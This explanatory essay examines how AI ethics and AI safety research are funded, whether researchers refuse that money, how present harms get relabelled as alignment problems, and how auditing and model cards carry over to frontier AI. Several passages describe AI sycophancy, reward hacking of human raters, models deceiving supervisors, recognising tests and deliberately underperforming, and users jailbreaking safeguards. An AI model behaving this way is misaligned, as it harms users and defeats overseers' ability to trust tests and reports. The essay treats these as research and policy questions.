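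The deepest disagreement may be about facts and values. Bristow and colleagues think one of its main sources is the question of how likely people are to lose control of AI. Safety researchers generally expect that developers will eventually be able to build systems beyond anyone's control, while ethics researchers tend to consider this extremely unlikely for the foreseeable future. Anyone who holds the first view will want to spend more on preventing a loss of control. Safety researchers also mostly aim to protect the greatest number of people, including those not yet born, while ethics researchers give priority to the people who are already most burdened.

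Müller and Spielkamp go further and call genuine dialogue impossible as long as longtermists rely on expected value. They argue that if even a 1% chance of extinction is multiplied by an almost unlimited number of future people, no violation of anyone's rights today can compare. They also object that such probabilities are experts' opinions about something unprecedented, unlike the measured frequency of heads in repeated coin tosses. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to a Nature editorial that had dismissed talk of an AI doomsday, argues that the worse a disaster would be, the less probable it has to be before people can safely ignore it. Neither argument depends on who funds whom. Müller and Spielkamp do not consider near-term and long-term concerns incompatible in themselves, but they object that the longtermist framework is designed to override concern for present harms. Longtermists could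 go on using that framework without effective-altruist money.

Social media then made the division look simpler and angrier than it was. Bristow and colleagues argue that the press and social media overstate the conflict, and that people who see two hostile camps may start to act as if they belonged to one. The usual labels can also offend. Calling discrimination a "near-term" problem can suggest that those who work on it are short-sighted, and reserving "safety" for extinction implies that a wrongful arrest does not threaten the safety of the person arrested.

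They object mainly that two camps cannot describe the range of opinion. People disagree about whether AI will soon do most paid work, whether developers should publish their models for anyone to use, and whether a handful of companies is gaining undemocratic power. Someone's answer to one of these questions does not reliably predict their answers to the others. Security specialists, open-source developers, people outside the rich countries and "accelerationists", who want faster progress, do not fit neatly into either camp.

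If Bristow and colleagues are right, donors made one group within a varied community much larger and better organised, and people outside it then had to decide how to respond. "Split" is a misleading word for that. But the media did not simply invent the hostility. Bristow and colleagues withheld some of their references, and did not name the people who commented on their drafts, because the subject was so sensitive.

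## Why do some AI ethics researchers refuse this money?

AI ethics researchers who refuse money mostly doubt that a field can stay independent of its funders. But the well-documented refusals are of money from technology companies. There seems to be no published case of a named AI ethics researcher refusing, or pledging to refuse, a grant from an effective-altruist or longtermist funder. The reasons for refusing company money apply only partly to catastrophic-risk funders.

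### Refusing, not applying and not being asked

Luke Stark, who studies the social effects of AI at Western University in Ontario, turned down a $60,000 grant from Google in March 2021, although it came with no conditions. According to CNN's *Google offered a professor $60,000, but he turned it down. Here's why*, he had applied in late November 2020 because he thought Google was building a strong ethical AI team. Google dismissed Gebru, the team's co-leader, the next month.

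Black in AI, Queer in AI and Widening NLP, three groups that support under-represented researchers, announced in 2021 that they would stop taking Google's money in protest at its treatment of Gebru and other staff.

Gebru might well refuse money from effective altruists too, given her criticism of the movement, but she does not seem to have said whether anyone offered her any. In AlgorithmWatch's position paper, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp complain that longtermism and effective altruism receive "outsized resources". They explain how AlgorithmWatch chooses its priorities but do not say whose grants it would accept.

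Researchers who never apply leave even less evidence, and their reasons may be mundane. In the European AI & Society Fund's *Who's funding AI & Society work in Europe?* (2023), some of the fund's grantees said they did not apply for European Union money because the paperwork was too heavy. Other researchers may already have enough money. Emory News' *Mellon Foundation awards Emory $1.8 million to expand ethical AI research* (2026), for example, describes a grant led by Lauren Klein. A researcher with that kind of support has little reason to learn to present her work as a way to prevent catastrophe.

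Some researchers are never offered the money. Many of the European grantees said they struggled to get introductions to foundations that accept applications only by invitation. They were talking about foundations in general, but one catastrophic-risk funder, Coefficient Giving, has also moved staff time from open calls to finding projects itself.

Some researchers may still have refused privately. The European grantees worried that discussing their finances openly could hurt their chances of future grants, and a researcher who turned down a large funder could have the same worry about saying so. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's recommendation for Angelina Wang's lab suggests that other ethics researchers are willing to take the money.

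### Influence without instructions

Rediet Abebe, a computer scientist who co-founded Black in AI, said in VentureBeat's *From whistleblower laws to unions* that even honest researchers might worry about Google's money. She accepted that one person might keep funding and research apart, but said that "in aggregate there's going to be an influence". If many people take money from the same source, she argued, the whole community shifts towards work that serves the funder.

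Suppose 100 researchers each plan ten projects, two of which might displease a shared funder. If each researcher quietly drops one of those two, each has changed only a tenth of their plans, but the field has lost half of the projects that might displease the funder.

*Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference* (Young, Katell and Krafft, 2022) compares technology companies' support for AI ethics with the tobacco industry's support for health research. Tobacco companies funded scientists whose interests did not threaten them, such as those studying heredity and cancer. The industry's lawyers then cited the results as independent evidence that the link between smoking and lung disease was uncertain. The scientists could have done sound work without instructions and still helped to delay regulation.

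Their main example from AI is a paper that FAccT published in 2021. Pymetrics, a company that sells software for screening job applicants, paid researchers at Northeastern University to audit its product. The auditors checked the software against an American guideline and found that it passed. Under the guideline, each group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's, so if the software selected 50% of men, for example, it would have to select at least 40% of women.

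Pymetrics had set the scope of the audit, and four of the paper's eight authors worked for the company, including its chief executive. The paper disclosed these ties, but Pymetrics later advertised its product as "independently audited". Young and colleagues object that the auditors accepted the company's narrow definition of fairness, though they do not show that the result was wrong. They also doubt that anyone would have submitted the paper if the software had failed.

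### How far the comparison with companies holds

Catastrophic-risk funders can also influence a field by choosing which work to support. Campos and Schiff write that Open Philanthropy's grants for training, conferences and new organisations let it express its "strategic preferences and ideology". A fairness researcher who wanted a second grant might start studying advanced AI without anyone asking her to. The Future of Life Institute's 2018 competition went further and funded only work connected to AGI.

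The comparison is weaker on financial interest. Pymetrics could lose customers if an audit went badly, whereas Coefficient Giving has no hiring software to sell. Tobacco companies wanted to hide a danger, while catastrophic-risk funders want people to take one more seriously. These funders' money is therefore more likely to bias which subjects researchers choose than what they find about a particular product.

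The evidence of funders' influence is also much better in medicine than in AI. Young and colleagues cite reviews of many clinical trials that link company sponsorship to favourable results, and two studies of medical meetings in which every industry-sponsored contribution favoured its sponsor. They cite no such comparison for philanthropic grants in AI.

The difference between companies and philanthropists is smaller when a donor owns part of an AI company. If Anthropic's founders paid for an audit of Claude, the company's AI model, they would have much the same conflict of interest as Pymetrics. Some organisations concerned with catastrophic risk also refuse money for this reason. The testing organisation METR, for example, does not accept donations from AI companies or their executives.

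The OpenAI Foundation is also somewhere between a company and an independent philanthropy. Its $50 million in grants to community groups is unrestricted, and recipients may use any AI tool or none. But the programme exists to explore how AI can strengthen their work, so a group that decided AI was bad for the people it served might reasonably wonder whether it would be funded again.

### Objections to the worldview and the fortunes

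Some researchers may refuse because accepting a grant would improve the funder's reputation. Young and colleagues argue that companies take part in the FAccT conference to show that they are committed to ethics. A catastrophic-risk funder could similarly point to one fairness grant as proof that it cares about present harms, even if the grant were a small share of its spending. If Coefficient Giving gave $1 million to fairness research in 2026, for example, that would be at most 0.1% of what it expects to commit to AI safety.

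An application can also require researchers to argue from premises they reject. Loi and colleagues deny that human dignity is a quantity that enough future people could outweigh. A researcher who agrees would find it hard to write that discrimination matters because it might make a catastrophe more likely. But Loi and colleagues are willing to borrow forecasting and other quantitative methods, as long as justice and autonomy come first.

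Ethics groups may also want policymakers to see them as separate from the safety movement. The European AI & Society Fund worried that officials would take the Future of Life Institute's call for a pause as the view of civil society in general, when the fund's own grantees worked on rights and social justice. Accepting the institute's money could add to that confusion.

The source of a donor's wealth is another concern. Tech Brew's *Timnit Gebru debuts DAIR, an AI ethics group* (2021) quotes an article in which Gebru wrote that the technology leaders "who push out people like me" also control big philanthropy. The European AI & Society Fund says that newer foundations built on technology fortunes tend to give their founders more control and have fewer checks on how they are run. This could apply to Good Ventures, whose money comes partly from Facebook.

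But few researchers could refuse all technology money. One of DAIR's first funders was the Kapor Center, whose co-founder Mitch Kapor made his fortune in software, and the European groups relied heavily on Luminate, which draws on Pierre Omidyar's wealth. The objection makes more sense against a donor's conduct or control over research than against a whole industry.

The objection that people have duties to particular communities may be the hardest for an effective altruist to answer. In an interview with Navaroli in *Through to Thriving* (2025), Gebru described the hatred she saw on social media in Tigrinya, her mother tongue, during the war in Tigray. When she tried to get people to act, they asked why they should care about such a small group. When her institute began developing technology for Tigrinya, she again had to justify choosing it over other languages. She came to ask why she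 should not put her own communities first.

Effective altruists try to compare people's needs impartially, so they would probably ask Gebru the same question, though she was not talking about grantmakers. A researcher who feels a special duty to one community might expect a rejection and never apply. She might also think that a funder who asks this question misunderstands why she does the work.

### How DAIR pays for its independence

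DAIR opened in December 2021 with $3.7 million from the Ford, MacArthur, Rockefeller and Open Society foundations and the Kapor Center. SiliconANGLE (2021) reported that DAIR began as a project of another non-profit, Code for Science and Society, and planned to earn some of its income from consulting. Gebru later told Communications of the ACM that DAIR had considered several services but had no concrete plans.

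The MacArthur Foundation's *New Institute to Focus on Community-Rooted AI Research* describes DAIR as a response to the need for places where researchers can set the agenda. According to TIME, DAIR's researchers have used that freedom to study the poorly paid workers AI companies depend on and the beliefs of people trying to build AGI. An AI company would be unlikely to fund the research on workers, and a longtermist foundation would be unlikely to fund the research on AGI builders' beliefs.

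DAIR still depends on its donors. Gebru wrote in the article Tech Brew quoted that antagonising a potential funder would risk "the jobs of others at the institute" as well as her own. At Google, she had mainly risked her own job.

European groups that avoid company money can also lose their income when a few foundations change their priorities. Only one of the European AI & Society Fund's grantees reported accepting corporate donations, but two-thirds had money from at least one of the foundations behind the fund. Many expected to cut back or stop their work on AI if they could not replace the fund's grant, and some could offer staff only short contracts. A MacArthur programme manager told the fund that American foundations had become more interested in AI bias during the racial-justice protests of 2020, but that this interest was receding by 2023.

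### Are FAccT researchers hostile to collaboration?

Members of an effective altruism forum have disagreed about whether approaching ethics researchers is worth the effort. One member expected that the best-known critics would never accept the movement, and said that hostility had come only from the ethics side, but admitted to having a biased sample. Another replied that the critics were responding to real harms and to the safety community's much greater influence over AI companies.

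Others thought the pessimists were paying too much attention to a few angry people on Twitter. One had seen no evidence that most FAccT attendees were hostile. Another distinguished between FAccT researchers who work on abstract measures of fairness and those who come from marginalised communities or work directly with them. A researcher who had written papers with people in AI ethics argued that collaborators don't have to agree on philosophy to work on a project together. This researcher had also met safety researchers who considered work on justice and bias trivial and a waste of time.

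None of them offered a survey, but FAccT's finances support the more optimistic view. Young and colleagues list OpenAI, DeepMind, Facebook and Microsoft among the conference's 2021 sponsors, and at least nine members of its steering committee worked for technology companies. Young and colleagues also cite a study that found a large majority of AI ethics faculty at leading American computer science departments had received money from such companies. People who accept this money are unlikely to reject catastrophic-risk funders on principle. No such funder appears among the conference's sponsors for 2019 or 2021, though it is unclear whether any offered to sponsor it.

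### What researchers give up by refusing

Refusal can leave decisions to people who know less about present harms. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's Fairness Track needed evaluators who understood the subject. If Kasirzadeh, Gyevnár and Solaiman had declined, the fund might have chosen less informed people or dropped the track. Open Philanthropy's staff admitted that their 2025 list of research areas favoured subjects their evaluators knew. If ethics researchers keep away, those evaluators are less likely to learn about their work.

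By Abebe's reasoning, one person's refusal also achieves little, because the funder can give the money to someone else. A group can put more pressure on a funder by saying publicly what it wants changed. Young and colleagues describe academics withdrawing from a 2018 privacy conference in Amsterdam over sponsorship by the surveillance company Palantir, and starting a campaign for clear rules on sponsors. In 2021, members of the FAccT community complained that authors did not have to disclose their funding, and the conference introduced more detailed disclosures the next year.

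Young and colleagues argued that scholars who take part in FAccT lend authority to work they would not otherwise endorse, but they chose to publish this criticism at the conference itself. They wanted a public register of research funding and a much larger role for activists. A register could also help researchers who want to refuse money, since universities often pool funding and staff may not know who pays them.

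### What refusals mean for grant counts

A funder's grants database lists only the offers that researchers accepted. The table shows three situations in which 100 ethics researchers are eligible for money from an imaginary funder, and all three produce the same number of published grants.

| Situation | Applications | Offers | Published grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| The funder rejects most applicants | 50 | 2 | 2 |
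| Few researchers apply | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Most researchers decline their offers | 20 | 10 | 2 |

The funder approves 4% of applications in the first situation and 50% in the other two, but a critic who saw only the two grants might accuse it of exclusion in all three.

Researchers have probably declined few offers. If they had declined many, at least one of the movement's outspoken critics would probably have said so. A more plausible explanation for the lack of funding is that few researchers applied, but funders still bear some responsibility for that. For instance, Open Philanthropy's 2025 call for governance proposals excluded work without major relevance to global catastrophe, which gave most fairness researchers a good reason not to apply.

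Refusal is even less likely to explain the early grants. The Future of Life Institute held its competitions in 2015 and 2018, before the boycott of Google and Gebru's essay in Wired, and it did not suggest discrimination as a topic in 2015. Funders could make later years easier to interpret by publishing how many applications they received on each subject and how many offers researchers declined.

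## Which present-day harms were funded once they were called alignment problems?

Chatbots' flattery of their users is the only present harm that clearly qualified for money from catastrophic-risk funders as an alignment problem. The evidence for this is a call for proposals, not a particular grant. The same funders treated biased output mainly as a test case for general methods. Money for work on deepfakes and harm to children went largely to advocacy groups, which did not need to describe either as an alignment problem.

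### How a harm becomes an alignment problem

Imagine a chatbot that agrees with a man who believes strangers are sending him coded messages. The harm to him can lead to a grant in four steps:

1. Someone notices that the chatbot is making the man's delusion worse.
2. Researchers describe this as a failure of training. The developer wanted honest answers, but the chatbot learned to give answers that people like.
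3. They treat the flattery as a small version of a larger danger, in which a far more capable system pleases its overseers while hiding what it is doing.
4. A funder pays for the research because it may help to prevent the larger danger.

By the fourth step, the case for the grant no longer depends on how many people have delusions like his. Both descriptions of the chatbot can be true, so this kind of relabelling is not necessarily the opportunism that the Future of Life Institute warned applicants against before its 2018 competition.

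Open Philanthropy took the third step openly in its 2025 call for technical safety research. Its staff wanted researchers to explore the worst behaviour of current systems so that developers could better enforce rules on AI. The staff feared that sufficiently capable systems would learn to deceive the people who supervise them.

The guide for applicants, Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025), set a stricter test for one of the staff's favourite research areas. Projects had to look for "competent violations", in which a model skilfully pursues an undesirable goal. Misunderstandings and false statements made in error did not count, because the staff expected these "to resolve over time" as models improved. The test therefore excluded a chatbot that mistakenly says someone has a criminal record, even if that person loses a job over it, but included one that schemes against its supervisors in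 a laboratory without hurting anyone.

The table compares typical questions about four present harms.

| Harm | Under the ethics label | Under the alignment label |
|---|---|---|
| Flattery and delusions | Which users become dependent or unwell, and what does the company owe them? | Does training on people's ratings teach a model to fool the raters? |
| Toxic or biased output | Which groups does the output demean, and who decides what is offensive? | Can developers make a model keep to a rule whatever the user types? |
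| Deepfakes and manipulation | How can victims get an image removed or win compensation? | Can users get past a model's safeguards, and do models deceive their supervisors unprompted? |
| Harm to children | Should companies offer companion chatbots to children at all? | Does a model follow its developer's rules when a child is in distress? |

### Flattery and delusions

Companies train chatbots partly by asking people to rate answers, then adjusting the model to produce more of the answers that score well. If raters score a flattering answer above an honest one that is more useful to the user, the model learns to flatter. Researchers call the resulting tendency to flatter or agree with users sycophancy.

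Open Philanthropy invited research on "Reward hacking of human oversight". Its staff cited a study in which raters missed many errors in a model's answers, including critical ones, and preliminary evidence that training can teach models to exploit raters' blind spots. They preferred projects in which models gave egregiously bad answers that people still rated highly, and they wanted to know how such models would behave with no reward to gain.

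The staff did not mention flattery when they described this research area, but it fits their description closely. Open Philanthropy's earlier *Request for proposals for projects in AI alignment* had also covered reward hacking and ways to improve human feedback, so the interest seems to have come from a general worry about training rather than from reports of chatbot users with delusions.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found a similar division in the research literature. They list sycophancy among safety researchers' concerns, as an example of a system pursuing goals its designers did not intend. They list automated mental health tools and emotional over-reliance on AI among ethics researchers' concerns. One chatbot conversation could involve all three, but a project on AI systems misleading human raters could meet Open Philanthropy's criteria without including any users with a mental illness.

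Calling a harm an alignment problem also assumes that the developer did not want the behaviour. Meia Chita-Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, describes companion apps as "designed to emotionally hook users and cultivate attachment" (quoted in Hardin, 2026, *Governor DeSantis Directs Florida State Agencies to Partner with Future of Life*). If she is right, these chatbots are doing what their makers want, and making them follow their makers' wishes more closely could increase the harm.

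### Toxic and biased output

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh use a definition of toxicity and discrimination for ethics research in which the risk comes from a model "accurately reflecting natural speech", including its unjust and oppressive tendencies. If a developer tells raters to mark down insults and stereotypes, a model that produces an insult is breaking the developer's rule, and stopping it becomes a task for alignment researchers.

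Better preference training could therefore reduce toxic output, whatever the funder's reason for supporting it. But Open Philanthropy did not ask for research on bias for its own sake. In its guide, staff cited an attempt to reduce bias by adjusting a model's internal activity, which worked no better than carefully worded instructions, to show why researchers should compare such techniques with the best alternatives. They would have been just as satisfied with a technique that passed this comparison on some other behaviour.

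The guide treats privacy the same way. It cites studies of whether models can work out facts about anonymous writers from their style. An ethics researcher might worry that this could expose, for example, a dissident's identity. Open Philanthropy's staff were interested because a model that can infer hidden facts might also recognise when people are testing it, and behave well only during the test.

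A project can also take a form common in safety research and still be about fairness. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave $163,000 to Sarah Brown's laboratory for a benchmark of how well AI agents do "fair data science", according to the University of Rhode Island's *Sarah Brown*. Safety researchers often build benchmarks for agents, but Brown's measures fairness itself.

### Deepfakes and harm to children

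Deepfakes are harder to describe as an alignment problem, because a student who makes a fake nude image of a classmate gets what he asked for. The software has misbehaved only if its developer tried to forbid such images. Open Philanthropy accepted projects on users who trick a model into breaking its rules, but its staff were more interested in harmful behaviour that nobody had requested, especially when models seem to deceive their supervisors. That research concerns the risk that an AI manipulates the person overseeing it, rather than harm to people like the classmate, who may never have used it.

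Funders could also support work on these harms through advocacy groups. In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $468,000 for the Center for Humane Technology, which campaigns against manipulative technology. The grant was for general support, so the centre could choose how to divide it between children's safety and other work. Nearly three-quarters of the money came from the fund's Main Track evaluators, who could support a group like this without classifying its work as fairness or alignment. None came from the Fairness Track evaluators.

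### Encode's move from bail algorithms to catastrophic risk

Sneha Revanur founded Encode, originally called Encode Justice, in 2020, when she was 15. California had passed a law, SB 10, to replace money bail with pretrial risk assessment, and voters were about to decide whether to keep it. According to Mic's *These young activists are battling all-knowing tech*, Revanur had read a ProPublica investigation into similar risk assessment software. That software had labelled Black people likely future offenders at nearly twice the rate of white people.

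Some objections to the law had little to do with the software's accuracy. Human Rights Watch argued in *Californians Should Reject Proposition 25* (2020) that the law would also give judges nearly unlimited discretion to jail people and increase the power of law enforcement. That November, 56% of voters rejected the law, according to EPIC's *California Voters Reject Proposition to Mandate Pretrial Risk Assessment Use* (2020).

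Revanur told 80,000 Hours in 2026 that she had first worried that people would give too much authority to AI that was not good enough. She now worries more that society is underestimating how capable AI will become. Friends had tried to persuade her of this with little success, but she changed her mind after ChatGPT came out during her first year at college and she began using such systems every day.

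Encode later co-sponsored SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers to test advanced models. The governor vetoed it, but a weaker bill that Encode also co-sponsored, SB 53, became law the following year. Encode explained that SB 53 makes the largest developers publish their safety protocols and report major safety incidents to the state, and protects employees who expose dangers. *Sunny Gandhi*, a Tech Policy Press profile of one of Encode's vice-presidents, credits him with leading efforts towards the first US law on AI in nuclear weapons systems.

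Encode kept working on present harms. It campaigned for two federal bills against deepfake pornography, which it described as a form of child exploitation. It has also worked with parents who blame companion chatbots for their children's deaths, musicians who want to protect their voices, and conservative family groups. Revanur credits this coalition with helping to stop Congress from overriding state AI laws. Encode thus gained allies for catastrophic-risk legislation by working on harm to children, without anyone having to call that harm an alignment problem.

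The new laws on advanced models do little to help defendants whom court software rates as dangerous. In December 2019, 49 of California's 58 counties were using pretrial risk assessment, according to figures cited by the Electronic Frontier Foundation. California voters stopped the state from making the tools compulsory, but counties could keep using them.

Encode's funders come from both fields. InfluenceWatch's *Encode Justice* names Omidyar Network as an initial funder. Encode's *Donate* page lists the Future of Life Institute, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and the Heising-Simons Foundation, which has also supported the Algorithmic Justice League. Encode refuses money from corporations and from executives at leading AI companies, but accepts donations from ordinary employees of those AI companies.

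The only documented amount is the $516,000 that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in 2025 as general support for an organisation that had begun by opposing a discriminatory algorithm. The Freedom Track's evaluators, who look for ways to prevent concentrations of authority, recommended $504,000 of it, and the Main Track's evaluators recommended the other $12,000. The Fairness Track's evaluators recommended nothing.

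That grant cannot explain why Encode took up catastrophic risk, because the group had backed SB 1047 the year before. Earlier donations might have had some influence, but Encode does not publish their dates or sizes. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, complained that Encode's funding was not "fully disclosed", according to Fortune's *A 3-person policy non-profit that worked on California's AI safety law* (2025). He was defending a subpoena that OpenAI had served on Encode during OpenAI's legal fight with Elon Musk, so he had his own reasons to question the group's independence.

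### The Future of Life Institute's work with families

In 2018, the Future of Life Institute would fund only research connected to artificial general intelligence. But its *2025 Grants* lists support for "Unmasking AI", which reports on ethical risks and the relationship between technology companies and governments. Another grant paid for a "Pro-Family, Pro-Human AI" project at an institute that studies marriage, parenting and children's well-being.

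In December 2025 Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, publicly discussed AI with Megan Garcia, whose son died by suicide. She said a chatbot had "groomed" him, according to Central Florida Public Media's *DeSantis says his AI bill of rights will move forward* (2025). In March 2026 DeSantis told state agencies to work with the Future of Life Institute on a course to teach crisis counsellors to recognise when AI has contributed to a person's distress or emotional dependency, and on an official form that anyone can use to report harm from an AI product.

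Hardin, who announced the partnership for the institute, called it the first between a governor's office and a leading AI safety organisation. He gave no budget and did not say whether Florida or the institute would pay.

Neither project requires anyone to believe that chatbots are misaligned. Chita-Tegmark objects that companies build companion apps to create attachment, and counsellors can help a dependent teenager whether or not the developer intended the dependency. This is the clearest case of an organisation concerned with existential risk working on a present harm without treating it as an alignment problem. But it took up an issue with strong appeal to conservative parents rather than the racial and gender bias that Buolamwini and Gebru had studied.

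### What Coefficient Giving did after renaming its programme

In October 2025 Open Philanthropy, soon to become Coefficient Giving, renamed its AI programme from "Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence" to "Navigating Transformative AI". Its staff wrote that they "anticipate wanting to broaden the scope of our AI grantmaking over time", but the additions they discussed were potential benefits of AI, such as faster scientific discovery, better health and greater prosperity. Coefficient Giving also said it was "not changing how we prioritize and evaluate grantmaking opportunities".

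Its spending since then fits that promise, with large grants to Resolution and Redwood Research for alignment and for controlling deceptive AI. The June 2026 call on health and prosperity extended its AI work to jobs and poverty, but seems to belong to its global health work rather than to the renamed programme.

### What relabelling leaves out

A system can discriminate while working as its designers intended. EFF objected that pretrial tools learn from data produced by a racially biased justice system. Suppose that 10% of released defendants in each of two neighbourhoods commit another offence, but police arrest half of these offenders in one neighbourhood and a quarter in the other. Software that predicted arrests perfectly would put the average risk at 5% in the first and 2.5% in the second. It would rate one group as twice as dangerous, although both reoffend equally often. Making the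 software follow its designers' instructions more reliably would not help.

The language of alignment sometimes describes discrimination well, as when an algorithm optimises a poor substitute for the real goal. The California Assembly Democratic Caucus's *Legislation to be Introduced to Protect Californians from AI-Driven Discrimination* (2025) cites a hospital algorithm that used past spending on health care to estimate how much care patients needed. Black patients, who are more often poor, tended to spend less, so the algorithm rated them as healthier than white patients who were equally sick.

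Even so, this algorithm would probably have failed Open Philanthropy's test for competent violations, because it broke no rule that its developers had set. The staff preferred to study behaviour that developers had clearly tried to forbid, and to avoid cases where "it's genuinely unclear how the model ought to behave". That is a sensible way to test whether developers can make a model obey, but it takes their rules as given, and many disputes in AI ethics are about who should write those rules. Human Rights Watch, for instance, wanted the state not to adopt a risk-assessment tool at all, rather than to adopt a more obedient one.

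Working conditions can also easily be overlooked when a harm is described as an alignment problem. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that research on software that manages employees appeared almost exclusively in the ethics literature, as did research on data collection without consent and automated decisions that people cannot appeal. Ethics researchers also study the abuse of crowdworkers who label data for AI companies. Researchers who work on reward hacking study the people who rate a model's answers as a source of error. An ethics researcher might also ask what those people earn and how much disturbing material they have to read.

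### Do shared methods matter more than labels?

The best defence of relabelling is that a useful method works whatever the grant was called. A way to stop models from exploiting raters' mistakes could protect people with delusions now and help to control more powerful systems later. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh point out that work on shared problems can also avoid duplicated effort. But they warn that groups which merely divide the labour can end up rediscovering each other's ideas, or mentioning the other side's concerns without changing their own priorities.

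In *S-Process Tracks*, the Survival and Flourishing Fund describes making advanced AI serve fairness and freedom as both "a moral imperative in its own right" and a "stepping-stone" to reducing future risks. It created a separate track for each because it thought values associated with the left or the right might otherwise get too little support.

The fund's 2025 results suggest that an application's label matters less than who evaluates it. Applications aimed at fairness, alone or together with freedom, received $14.3 million of the $34.3 million recommended, or 42%. Many applicants evidently found it easy to present their work as serving fairness. But the Fairness Track's evaluators, who were chosen for their commitment to fairness, recommended only $1.8 million in the whole round, so other evaluators and the fund's averaging formula must have accounted for at least 87% of the money for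 those applications.

Shared methods help most when a present harm and a feared catastrophe have the same technical cause, as flattery and the deception of overseers may. They do much less for a worker who cannot appeal a scheduling program's decision, because that worker needs a right of appeal rather than a better model. Even research on flattery can miss the harm to current users if it measures only how often a model misleads its raters. A funder could ask the same team to study what happens to vulnerable users over several months. That would require research with people, which Silva and Oduro found to be rare in AI safety.

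## Can tools built for algorithmic accountability help govern catastrophic risk?

Tools built for algorithmic accountability can help govern catastrophic risk, mainly by letting outsiders check what AI companies claim about their products. They are much less useful for estimating the chance of a disaster that has never happened. AI ethics researchers invented some of these tools, such as model cards, and borrowed others from older fields such as computer security. Several now appear in laws and company policies on the most capable AI systems, known as frontier models.

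### From model cards to system cards

A model card is a document that a developer publishes alongside a model. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed one or two pages on what the model is for, what it shouldn't be used for, what data its developers used, and how well it works for different groups of people. Eight of the nine authors, including Gebru, worked at Google, and the ninth, Inioluwa Deborah Raji, was then at the University of Toronto. They named no outside funder.

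One of their two examples was a card for Perspective API, software that rates how toxic an online comment is. The first version performed badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian". The card showed the first version's results next to those of the fifth, which treated such words much more equally. A customer who saw only an average score could easily have missed the problem.

Model cards spread widely. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) analysed about 32,000 of them and found that they had a moderate effect on how often people downloaded a model, so developers have some practical reason to write them.

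AI companies now also publish system cards, which describe the behaviour and risks of a whole AI system. Some are still called model cards, as Google's was for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think in 2025, but their purpose has partly changed. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) cites Google's card among the documents in which companies deliberately withhold details of how someone might use a model to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. California's SB 53 requires a related kind of disclosure, the publication of safety protocols.

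Mitchell and colleagues warned that a model card is only as reliable as the people who write it, and also recommended outside audits. Brundage and colleagues found that in December 2025 system cards still often omitted the methods behind a test, and that companies sometimes did not name the outsiders who ran it.

### What followed *Gender Shades*

*Gender Shades* is one of the founding audits of commercial AI. In April and May 2017, Buolamwini and Gebru tested three face classifiers on portraits of parliamentarians. Three people labelled the portraits, and a dermatologist made the final decision on skin type. To check whether poorer photographs from the African parliaments could explain the errors, Buolamwini and Gebru looked separately at the South African portraits, which were about as sharp as the European ones and showed both lighter- and darker-skinned people. Microsoft's software misclassified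 23.8% of the darker-skinned women in this group and nobody else.

*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) reported that all three companies released new versions within seven months of the audit, and that their error rates for darker-skinned women fell by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. It also reported error rates for the same group of 31.4% for Amazon and 22.5% for Kairos, neither of which the first audit had covered. This suggests that publicly naming a company puts pressure on it but may not put the same pressure on its competitors. The evidence is not conclusive, because nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so they may have been improving too.

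Frontier auditing draws directly on this work. Brundage and colleagues cite *Actionable Auditing* as evidence that developers fix problems after outsiders find them, and build on audit research by Raji, Buolamwini, Gebru and Mitchell. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) to promote independent audits and develop standards for them. AVERI does not conduct audits itself. Its funders include Coefficient Giving, according to Kahn (2026), *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*.

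Buolamwini and Gebru tested products that anyone could try. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to see confidential information as well, including training records, and to interview staff. They propose four levels of assurance. At level 1, the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. An example is METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. At level 4, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues write that levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible.

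European rules now provide for some outside testing. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers of models posing "systemic risks" need to give external evaluators free access, according to Kahn. The code is a guide to complying with the EU's AI Act, which also requires a conformity assessment (a check against legal requirements) before companies can sell AI for uses such as deciding who gets a loan. But an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

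### What a clean test cannot rule out

Buolamwini and Gebru needed only 1,270 photographs because the difference they found was so large. About 271 showed darker-skinned women and 385 lighter-skinned men. IBM's software misclassified roughly 94 of those women and one of those men, a gap of 34.4 percentage points. Chance could easily have shifted that gap by five points, but not by 34. With a tenth as many photographs, the software would still have misclassified roughly nine of 27 women and probably none of 38 men.

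A failure that happens once in many thousands of uses is much harder to find. Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a single failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To get a limit with 95% confidence, testers find the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) ÷ n ≈ 3 ÷ n

A failure rate of one in 1,000 is therefore still possible after 3,000 trials without a failure. The table shows how slowly the highest rate still possible falls with more testing.

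| Trials without a failure | Failure rate still possible | Expected failures at that rate in 10 million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in 1 million | 10 |
| 3 billion | 1 in 1 billion | 0.01 |

If a single failure could cause a catastrophe, even the third row is far from reassuring. The calculation is also optimistic because it assumes the system behaves the same in tests as in ordinary use. Brundage and colleagues expect more capable systems to be more likely to underperform on purpose. If a model can recognise a test, even a million clean trials may be poor evidence of how it will behave elsewhere.

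The same limit applies to rare harms that ethics researchers study, because the chance of finding a harm through random testing depends on how often it occurs. A chatbot that encourages self-harm in one conversation in a million would almost certainly pass a random test of 3,000 conversations.

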